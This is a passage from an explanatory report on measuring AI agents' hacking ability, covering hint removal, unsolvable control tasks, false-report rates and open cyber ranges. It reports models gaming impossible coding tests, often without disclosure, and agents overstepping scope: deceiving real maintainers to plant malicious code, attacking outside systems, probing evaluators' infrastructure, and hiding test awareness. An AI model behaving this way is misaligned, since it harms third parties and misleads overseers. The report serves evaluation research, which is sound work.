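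Evaluators can also withhold the location by widening the area the agent must search. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes a 2025 experiment with the cloud security company Wiz. The companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident, and an experienced human tester solved them in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine when they knew which website to attack. In a second test, the agents got only the domain that hosted all the challenges and had to choose their own targets. They no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much.

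The agents jumped between websites and tested superficial problems instead of following up promising ones. But each success still cost only $1 to $10, so losing the hint would do little to deter a criminal. The wide search was also much easier than a real one, because the domain was full of planted flaws and the agents could still use flags to confirm success. Irregular observed that agents without such a signal tend to report flaws that aren't there and exaggerate minor findings, though it gives no rate for either.

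A hint can also send an agent to the wrong place. In a real investigation into how an intruder had got into a customer's server, Wiz investigators gave an agent three directories that a scan had turned up. The agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour, nearly all aimed at those directories, and found nothing. A human investigator then ran a larger scan and in about five minutes found an exposed control page that still had its default password. The comparison favored the human, who had watched the agent fail and used a list of possible addresses almost six times as long as the one behind the agent's leads. Still, the agent never questioned whether its three leads were the right ones.

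### More code around the same flaw

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested how often OpenAI's o3 model found the same flaw when given more code. Heelan had already found the flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a use-after-free, meaning the program could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan ran o3 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, asking for a report each time, and it found the flaw in 8 runs. Given about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in 1 of 100 runs.

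If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. The drop is probably real, but whether it is twofold or twentyfold is unknown.

The smaller test made the search easier in ways that a vulnerability hunter couldn't copy exactly. Heelan included every function that the relevant code called, down to a depth of three calls, and chose that depth because it took in everything needed to understand the flaw. The instructions also told the model to look for use-after-free errors. They did leave open whether there was anything to find, since Heelan asked the model to report nothing rather than report a false flaw. In the smaller test, o3 reported no flaw in 66 runs and made 28 false reports. (With the 8 correct ones, these published counts add up to 102.)

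The longer text gave the model more places to look, and the model may also have read each of them less carefully. An evaluator could separate these two effects by giving the model all 12,000 lines and telling it which function to examine. If success returned to 8%, not knowing where to look would explain the drop.

In the larger test, o3 found a similar flaw that nobody had reported, in code that Heelan had left out of the smaller test. This flaw became CVE-2025-37899. The model did worse by the test's own measure when it was given more code, but it did better at finding new flaws in Linux.

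### Starting from a crash

CyberGym agents have to produce an input that triggers a flaw. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the agent starts with such an input and has to carry out the next part of the attack, making the vulnerable program run the attacker's own code. The benchmark has 898 tasks covering ordinary programs, the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, and the Linux kernel. Evaluators can separately include or withhold the triggering input, the description and the patch. By default, they withhold only the patch.

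With those defaults and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. These results show what the models could do when they started from a known crash. Measuring how much the crash helped would require a second run without it.

An audit should also record whether security protections were turned off, which helps the agents without giving them information. Wang and colleagues had turned off standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to predict where code and data are. When they turned these protections on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Most real attackers would face at least some of these protections.

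An input that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but not that anyone can use it to take control. ExploitGym's builders did not have a working attack for every task, and they say that some tasks may be impossible. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that the flaw was unusable. Some of those decisions may have been correct, so a low score on ExploitGym is weaker evidence of low ability.

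The strongest models often used a different flaw from the one in their instructions. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but 69 and 90 of these, respectively, didn't count as successes for this reason. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. In a few cases it gave up on the flaw it was given and searched for a new one. Evaluators should use the stricter count, which excludes these captures, to judge how dangerous a particular flaw is, but the total number of flags is a better measure of how dangerous the model is.

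### Hints that real attackers have too

Attackers don't need to discover most of the flaws they use. Vendors publish notices describing flaws and the versions that have them, and anyone can compare an open-source project's code before and after a patch. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that attackers routinely study patches to build attacks on systems that haven't installed them, and they designed CyberGym's Level 3 to test this kind of work.

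*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls Level 1 the most realistic of the four levels, because the crash record and the patch reveal part of the solution. That is reasonable for a developer who has just received a bug report and hasn't written a fix, but Level 3 is closer to the situation of a criminal on the day after the fix comes out.

Triggering inputs are public less often. Vulnerability notices commonly describe a flaw in words and leave readers to work out how to trigger it. But some of ExploitGym's inputs came from places where an attacker could also look. Reports from syzbot, an automated tester for the Linux kernel, include a program that triggers the flaw. For some flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the benchmark's builders recovered the input from tests the engine's developers had published with the patch. For other tasks,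 the builders did work that an attacker would have to repeat, such as cutting a full attack down to the part that triggers the flaw or having Claude Opus 4.6 write an input from scratch.

The crash signal is realistic for open-source software, since an attacker can compile a private copy with the same error checks and test many inputs on it. It is less realistic for a remote server that returns no feedback.

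When a model is given a description of a flaw or its patch, its score can therefore be a fair estimate of how often it could complete the same step in an attack on a known flaw. The evaluator still has to allow for the owner's protections and for steps that the benchmark leaves out. CyberGym's agents, for example, only have to crash a program, and an attacker would have to do much more than that to steal a company's data.

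For attacks on unknown flaws, the same score is too high. A real attacker has to find which page of a website has the flaw, or search all of a large program instead of the few thousand lines around the flaw. CyberGym's Level 0 is closer to this, but every program in it still has a flaw known to crash it.

### Signs that a task is a test

A planted route may make the network look too tidy to be real, which can reveal to a model that it is in a test. Sometimes evaluators say so in the prompt, as when CyberGym's evaluators tell the agent that it is "competing on a CyberGym Level 1 task". A model that recognised the name could infer that someone had already confirmed a solution. It might then search harder than it would in a real network, or behave more cautiously because it expected someone to read the log.

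Models can recognise tests but seldom say so unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of ordinary use with accuracy well above chance. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested and found them extremely rarely. This gives only a lower bound on how often the models recognised a test, since a model can do so without writing it down.

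The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism* reviews an experiment in which adding or removing models' reasoning about being tested changed how often they took covert actions. Another group made similar changes to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. When Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal awareness of being tested, safety-related behaviour shifted in different directions in different models. These experiments mostly concern whether a model behaves well, not whether it can break into a network, so they give no basis for adjusting a hacking score.

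*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. A request to break into a bank's network might look like a test even in real use, so that suspicion doesn't make the test less representative. A machine named after a benchmark, or a password left in an oddly convenient file, would appear only in the test. Evaluators can treat these clues like any other hint by rewriting the prompt without the benchmark's name, adding ordinary clutter to the network, and seeing whether the score changes.

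### Where these benchmarks stand in 2026

Newer models have made several of these comparisons obsolete. The best agents scored about 20% on CyberGym's Level 1 when it came out in June 2025. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by depthfirst, a security company that also builds its own tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies have since claimed more than 90%. Some of the remaining failures come from descriptions that don't match the patch, or from inputs that trigger a different flaw, so the difference between 90% and 95% may mean little. Most companies still publish only Level 1 results, so readers can't compare them with Level 0 results to see how much the models depend on the description.

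Models have improved just as fast without the description. *CyberEvolver* lists a February 2026 score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, with neither a description nor source code. In 2025, the best agents scored at most about 13% without the description. A description can add no more than 10 percentage points to a score of 90%, so a discount based on GPT-4's results would badly underestimate a current model.

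The model's training data may also have included the descriptions. The CVE-Bench flaws became public in May and June 2024, early enough to be in the training data of a model released in 2026, so leaving a notice out of the prompt may not withhold it. Wang, Shi and colleagues checked for this problem in CyberGym by comparing older flaws with recent ones and found no strong effect, but the models they tested are now old. The safest way to withhold a description is to use an unpublished flaw.

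In mid-2026, models still scored well below the maximum on benchmarks that start from a known flaw and ask for a complete attack. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 ExploitGym tasks, or 17%, and it kept solving more after the two-hour limit when the researchers gave it six hours. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, explains in its July 2026 evaluation of the open-weight model Kimi K3 that ExploitBench also gives the model a vulnerability. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved full control in 41 tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models in the comparison did so in an average of 20.

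CyberGym-E2E, a later benchmark from the Berkeley group behind CyberGym, has 920 tasks from 139 projects and requires the agent to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it and then repair the code. depthfirst also wants evaluators to count how many false reports an agent makes for each real flaw it finds, which they can't do if the agent is told what to look for.

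## Adding control tasks that have no solution

Evaluators can count an agent's false reports only if some of its targets contain nothing to report. They can include such targets by adding unsolvable controls, which are tasks that look like the others but have no legitimate solution. A model's behaviour on these tasks shows how often it falsely claims success and how many resources it uses before giving up. It can also show whether the model breaks rules when it can't succeed by following them.

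### Building a control and proving that it works

For hacking tests, the most direct control is a repaired copy of a vulnerable program. The evaluator applies only the developers' patch, so the two versions may differ by just a line or two. The evaluator then reruns the input that used to crash the program, or the script that used to break in, to confirm that it now fails. The program's ordinary functions must still work, because a model could easily recognise a target that doesn't work.

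A repaired program lacks one known flaw but may contain others. In Heelan's experiment, o3 found an unreported Linux flaw close to the one Heelan was testing, and the same could happen with any repaired program. If a report on repaired code describes a different flaw, someone has to check the report before counting it as false.

Evaluators also need to delete the project's change history, which would reveal the repair. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) mentions a coding model that got about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers by copying fixes from that history. The paper's auditing tool, BenchJack, reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. On SWE-bench, adding a nine-line file made the tests report a pass. A model that found such a flaw could pass unsolvable tasks as well as solvable ones, so evaluators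 should try to cheat their own scoring program before testing a model.

When automatic tests grade a task, evaluators can make it unsolvable by having the tests contradict the task's written description. If one test demands the answer 4 and another demands 5 for the same input, no ordinary function can pass both. If the evaluator instead changes a single test from 4 to 5, the task is unsolvable only if the description makes clear that 4 is right. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found hidden tests that required details the description never mentioned. If an evaluator alters a detail like that, a model can pass the new test without contradicting the description.

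Evaluators can also remove something that the solution needs, such as the flag in a capture-the-flag task. The agent may still break into the server, but it can't find a flag that isn't there, and a long random string is too hard to guess. This is very strong proof that the task has no solution, provided that the expected answer isn't stored on another machine the agent could reach. The scoring program doesn't need an expected answer, because every submission is wrong. Evaluators should still record whether the agent broke in, since that shows skill.

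Removing an earlier link, such as the password that leads from one machine to the next, gives less assurance that the task is unsolvable. The original solution script will fail at the missing link, but a model may find a way around it, just as two OpenAI models found routes through AISI's later range that its designers hadn't planted.

With any of these methods, evaluators should run the known solution on the control and confirm that it fails only at the altered step. Otherwise, the control may be impossible for a reason they didn't intend.

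### ImpossibleBench

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes coding tasks impossible by changing their tests. It starts with 103 hard algorithm puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote two altered versions of each. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test, and the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result.

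The models could read and edit the tests. They had up to ten submissions, and after each one they learned which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. Zhong and colleagues therefore counted every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, o3 passed 49%, and all the models tested averaged 38%. Models cheated much less on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

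The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected result, or that redefined "equals" so every comparison succeeded. Some solutions counted how often the test had called them and returned a different answer on the second call.

The cheating rate depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model had a way to stop. The looser instructions in the table still told models not to modify the tests, but didn't tell them to stop if they found a contradiction.

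| Change to the set-up | Conflicting tasks from | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
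| An option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

A model could stop by submitting a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the run at once. In the main experiment, models had to continue for a fixed number of turns even if they had already noticed the contradiction. Much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 may therefore have happened because they had turns left and no legitimate way to use them. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, and it lowered scores on the original tasks only slightly. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also hurt honest performance. Making the tests read-only prevented models from editing them but not from cheating in other ways.

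Zhong and colleagues checked the altered SWE-bench tests by running them on code with the original developers' fix and on code with no fix. They kept an alteration only if both versions failed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because those had no standard solutions.

The check misses broken test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration had broken the test file. Some of the files wouldn't compile. Both the original fix and an empty fix fail on such a file, so the task looks like a valid control. But a model can't pass it either, unless it repairs or replaces the test file. Broken controls can therefore make models seem more honest than they are. Evaluators could catch them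 by confirming that the original fix passes every test except the altered one.

### Impossible coding tasks in 2026

Newer models differ far more from one another. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and Gemini 3.6 Flash in all 120. Both rewrote their solutions to satisfy the contradictory test, and neither edited the test file.

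A programmer who satisfies a bad test does much less harm if they say so. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly explained the conflict in only 19 of its 103 cheating attempts, and Gemini 3.6 Flash never did.

The same researchers also asked models what they would do in written dilemmas. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the shortcut in 200 dilemmas, so its answers didn't predict its behavior on a real task. Running the impossible tasks cost only $14.23, so relying on the written dilemmas instead is hard to justify.

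### Repaired code and the AISLE exchange

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 featured a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an attacker without a password take over any machine running a common file-sharing service. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do a large part of the same analysis. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he took the faulty function out of its surrounding code, explained where its input came from, and asked eight models to look for vulnerabilities. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

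Fort acknowledged that this didn't show the models could find the flaw on their own in a whole operating system. The test also left out the repaired function. After publication, Chase Brower gave it to GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this "a very fair test" and on April 9 published results for six models, with three runs on each version of the function.

| Model | Reported the flaw in the old version | Cleared the repaired version |
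|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the old version but made false reports in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired one. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would have matched the bottom three models, although those models understood something about the code, since they had described the original flaw correctly. On the repaired version, models invented attacks that relied on a negative length, which the code can't store. Fort thought the prompt had probably nudged them towards finding something, and argued that a working system needs a separate stage to filter out such errors.

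Fort had also used a different kind of control, a short program that looks vulnerable but has never been. It appears to put a user's text into a database command, but a list operation discards the text first. Many large models reported a vulnerability anyway. Of 13 Anthropic models, only Opus 4.6 and, less clearly, Sonnet 4.6 got it right, while some small open models traced the list correctly. The program comes from a well-known public benchmark, so some models may have seen it in training.

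In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar later gave the flawed and repaired FreeBSD code to five local model set-ups. Four told the two versions apart, and the fifth cleared the repaired code in all six reruns. GPT-OSS-20b was among the four, although it had failed all three of Fort's runs on the repaired function. Three runs with one prompt are therefore too few to estimate a model's false-report rate, and the instructions may matter as much as the model.

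clearbluejar then ran AISLE's scanner on the whole subsystem, about 50 files and 20,000 lines. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 30 findings that had passed its own checks. clearbluejar read all of them and found one real defect, which had nothing to do with the famous flaw. The scanner had missed that flaw, but in 17 reruns on the faulty file Gemma found it every time, so the miss was bad luck. The false findings were a more lasting problem.

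An extra filtering stage, which checked whether an attacker could reach the suspicious code, cut the 30 findings to five. For GPT-OSS-20b, it cut 21 findings to four. When clearbluejar fed in a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, the filter kept it in all five runs. All of this work cost about $12. clearbluejar built the filter in response to these findings and then tested it on them, so it may do less well on other code.

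The maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over networks, have received both useful and useless reports from such systems. Fort blames the many false reports for ending curl's bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. But AISLE's system has found five flaws in curl that were listed in the public CVE catalogue, and it now checks proposed changes before they ship. AISLE sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in telling the story this way, but its account fits the experiments above. A company that wants maintainers to trust its reports has to filter the model's output before sending it, rather than leave that work to them.

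### How many controls to use and what to tell the model

Pairing each flawed program with its repaired copy makes half of the tasks unsolvable. This is a sensible default for comparing models because it measures detection and false reports about equally well. Estimating how a model would do where flaws are rare takes many more controls. If a model makes no false reports on 30 controls, its actual false-report rate could still be nearly 10%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 controls with no false reports. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs with ten flaws, even a false-report rate of 0.8% would have made half of the reports false.

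The agent should start each task in a fresh session. Otherwise, it could compare the two copies of a program to find the repair, and after enough tasks it could learn what share had no solution.

Evaluators must then decide whether to tell the model about the controls. If they don't, the model will make some false reports because it assumes every target has a flaw. If they do, they shouldn't say how many targets are sound or which ones, and they must use the same wording on every task so that it doesn't reveal the controls. A change of instructions moved GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, so it is worth running a sample with and without the warning and publishing both results.

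A warning at the start may also lose its effect as a run goes on, and hacking runs can last more than a thousand actions. When Anthropic replayed moments from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, it added a reminder that only the named targets were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

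The model also needs a working way to answer "none found". In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable during a capture-the-flag test. It recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's set-up made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept looking for ways forward and eventually broke into an outside party's computer.

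Allowing a model to answer "none found" can also give it an excuse to stop trying. Anthropic looked for biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training, meaning cases where the model reasoned its way around a rule to reach a convenient conclusion. In 18.6% of the flagged cases, the model made up an excuse to give up, such as declaring a task impossible. Evaluators therefore have to count "none found" as a failure when the task has a solution.

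### Scoring detection, false reports and the cost of giving up

With solvable and unsolvable tasks in the same test, evaluators can report three figures:

- The detection rate is the share of flawed targets on which the model correctly reports the flaw.
- The false-report rate is the share of controls on which it reports a flaw that isn't there.
- The cost of giving up is what the model spends on a control before it answers "none found".

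Runs that reach the token cap without an answer need a separate count. The model hasn't made a false report, but it hasn't stopped on its own either, and it would have used more tokens under a higher cap.

Most of the money in a real search can go to targets where the model finds nothing and gives up. Suppose a model finds 70% of flaws and spends $4 on each target, whether or not the target has a flaw. In a test where every target is flawed, each success costs about $5.70. If only one real target in 100 has a flaw, the model spends $400 for every flawed target it examines, or about $570 per flaw found. A cheap scanner can still make that affordable. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that one scan and check takes about 60 seconds per file, with 100 files running at once.

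Evaluators who want a single score can give one point for a true report, nothing for "none found", and subtract c points for a false report. A model that thinks its report has probability p of being right then gains by reporting only if

p > c ÷ (1 + c)

When c, the penalty for a false report, is 0, as in most hacking tests, guessing never lowers the model's score. With c = 1, the model should report only if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 9, more than 90%. The penalty should be higher where false reports take more work to check. Evaluators should choose c before the test and tell the model what it is. Otherwise, they will penalise it for breaking a rule it didn't know.

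### AISI's accidental test in July 2026

Evaluators can make a task look unsolvable by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

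Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win over its maintainers. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

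In some runs, AISI gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the other one, according to a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). The range still had its planted route, but these agents lacked what they needed to solve it as intended. AISI says the agents wrongly concluded that any solution would require going outside the task. From the agents' perspective, this was close to an unsolvable control.

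The mistake can't explain all of the overstepping, because it also happened in some runs where agents had the right instructions. AISI's incident report doesn't break down the ten runs by prompt, so it's hard to tell how much the mistake contributed. The same reader notes that the prompt told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. The prompt didn't tell them what they must not do on the internet, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

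Schneier concluded from the prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules, not broken them. The technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), also leaves open whether the models knew they were dealing with real people. An agent that deceives a real maintainer is dangerous either way, but evaluators who want to measure rule-breaking have to write the rule down first. AISI is now adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, along with tighter network controls and live monitoring.

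AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes an earlier, similar warning. A faulty set-up made another hacking task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert, but the attempt failed because those systems were secure.

Anthropic later deliberately built such a task in a simulation, a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The rate was 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also correctly treated at least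 part of the situation as fake.

### Whether controls measure ability or honesty

A sceptic could object that unsolvable tasks don't measure dangerous ability, because a model may give up on one out of honesty or laziness, or keep going because it is following instructions.

The evidence on rule-breaking in impossible tasks largely supports the sceptic. The strict instructions that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating made no significant difference to scores on the original puzzles, so they changed its behaviour and not its skill. Anthropic also tested models on a simulated task in which they could reach the flag only by attacking an outside company, and it deliberately made the attack easy. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed scoring did in 38% of runs. In AISI's hacking tests, every model sometimes tried to cheat, with no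 clear trend as capability rose. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Repaired code is different, because anyone hunting for flaws needs to be able to tell a fixed function from a broken one. The false-report rate still depends on both that skill and how readily the model reports flaws. Evaluators can separate the two by testing each model with both bold and cautious instructions. Suppose model A finds 80% of flaws with a 40% false-report rate when bold, and 60% with a 10% rate when cautious, while model B finds 80% with a 10% rate. At the same false-report rate, B finds a third more flaws than A, but a test without controls could have scored them both at 80%.

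Persistence and rule-breaking also affect how dangerous a model is, even though they aren't skills. An agent that tries routes its evaluators had ruled out would be useful to a criminal, and the July incident shows that it can threaten outsiders even when nobody intends harm. Evaluators should therefore report this behaviour separately from the capability estimate. Counting a cheating run as a success overstates the skill the model has shown, while counting it as a failure may hide its ability to solve the task honestly. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated the cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR considers none of these figures reliable.

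## Testing on targets with no planted route

Evaluators who build an unsolvable control know that it has no solution, but attackers rarely know whether a real network has a way in. An open target reproduces this uncertainty because the evaluators plant no route and don't know beforehand whether a way in exists.

Success on an open target is strong evidence of ability, because the model found a way in that nobody planted. Failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have missed a route or there may have been none. A test on open targets without defenders measures q × s from the earlier formula, the share of targets with a findable route multiplied by the model's success rate on those targets. If a model breaks into 30% of open targets, it may have found a route into every target that has one, or every target may have a route and the model missed 70% of them.

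For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. If the targets are a fair sample of the networks a government worries about, 30% is the figure it needs, apart from the effect of defenders. But the two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the model has already broken into every target that has a route, a better model can't break into any more of them. If the other 70% also had routes and the model missed them, the next model could break into more than three times as many targets.

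### Making a failure informative

The simplest remedy is to run several models on the same target. If one succeeds, that proves a route exists, so the other models' failures count as they would on a task with a guaranteed solution.

The overlap between two models' successes also gives a rough estimate of how many solvable targets neither has broken into. Suppose model A breaks into 30 of 100 targets and model B into 20, with 10 in common. A has then broken into half of the targets that B showed to be solvable. If A breaks into half of all solvable targets, about 60 are solvable, which is 20 more than the two models have broken into between them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting the marked ones in the next. The method assumes that the models succeed independently, but they probably tend to find the same easy routes, which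 increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Expert attackers can also prove that a target has a route by finding one, provided they get the same starting point and objective as the model. If the experts fail too, a route is less likely to exist, but they may have missed one.

A larger budget reduces the risk that evaluators stop the model too early. But if the model never succeeds, they have no success curve to extrapolate. If it hasn't broken in after a hundred million tokens, it may have been one step away, or the task may have been impossible.

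Partial milestones can help tell these cases apart. *FrontierCyber* describes Irregular's benchmark of open targets, in which the firm's staff hide markers in the systems they test. A web browser on a phone, for example, has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the device. Irregular installs an app with a unique name, and if that name turns up in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's restrictions. If a model is still reaching new milestones when its tokens run out, a larger budget is worth trying.

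Evaluators have to choose such markers in advance, so the markers show only the kinds of progress the evaluators foresaw. Irregular therefore also has experts review logs, and it gives separate credit for steps such as finding a real flaw or building part of a working attack.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published test results from Zero Energy, an open target and its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the US security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, the aim was to test whether models could find and exploit an attack path on their own in a network that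 had gone through this kind of review.

Zorz (2026) summarises the technical report in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The network had three Active Directory forests, one each for corporate work, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. Each forest is a separate installation, so an intruder who controls one doesn't automatically control the others. The defences included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each machine.

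The model started on a Kali Linux machine that could connect to the network, but it had no account on that network. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove it by recovering the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often log in with the hash alone.

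GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Still, the newer models' successes make Sol's failures much more informative. If AISI had tested only Sol, it couldn't have known whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in.

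GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in the headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, comes from the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Some reports compare those five hours with the five months it took to build the test, but as Thesis9 points out, passing a test is a different task from making one. The comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

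The models' methods also differed from those AISI had seen on earlier ranges. They designed experiments to test hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on cryptography and the inner workings of Windows and network protocols. On a range with a planted route, a model may get a long way by trying well-known techniques until one works. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

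Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, so the model is clearly reliable on this network. But all 23 successes came on the same network, so they provide a lot of evidence about s and very little about q. Even if AISI had picked the network at random, a sample of one network that has a route is consistent with almost any value of q.

The low cost matters more when a route isn't guaranteed, because an attacker could afford many failures. If only one network in 20 had a route, and each attempt cost $168 whether or not it worked, each break-in would cost about $3,400. Failed attempts may cost more than $168, since a model can keep searching until its budget runs out. Even at $34,000 per break-in, a criminal who expected a large ransom could make a profit if nobody was defending the networks.

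### An accidental way in

AISI misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage logins, directly from the Kali machine. AISI had intended them to break into the company's external machines first.

The models still had no credentials, but AISI says they effectively started with a foothold. Agents in The Last Ones start from much the same position, so the mistake makes the two ranges a little easier to compare. It also means the test can't show whether the Astra models could have broken in from outside.

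The router error was accidental, so nobody had left clues to it or confirmed that it led anywhere. It gave the models access to the internal servers but not control of them, and AISI hadn't deliberately planted flaws for the remaining steps. Real companies misconfigure routers too. The runs are therefore good evidence that the Astra models don't need someone to prepare a route for them.

They are weaker evidence of how often real networks have such a route. The error was in equipment that AISI had set up for a simulation, and a company's own router might not have a similar one. But specialists had spent months securing this network, and most companies maintain larger ones with less expert help. Zero Energy doesn't show which of these matters more.

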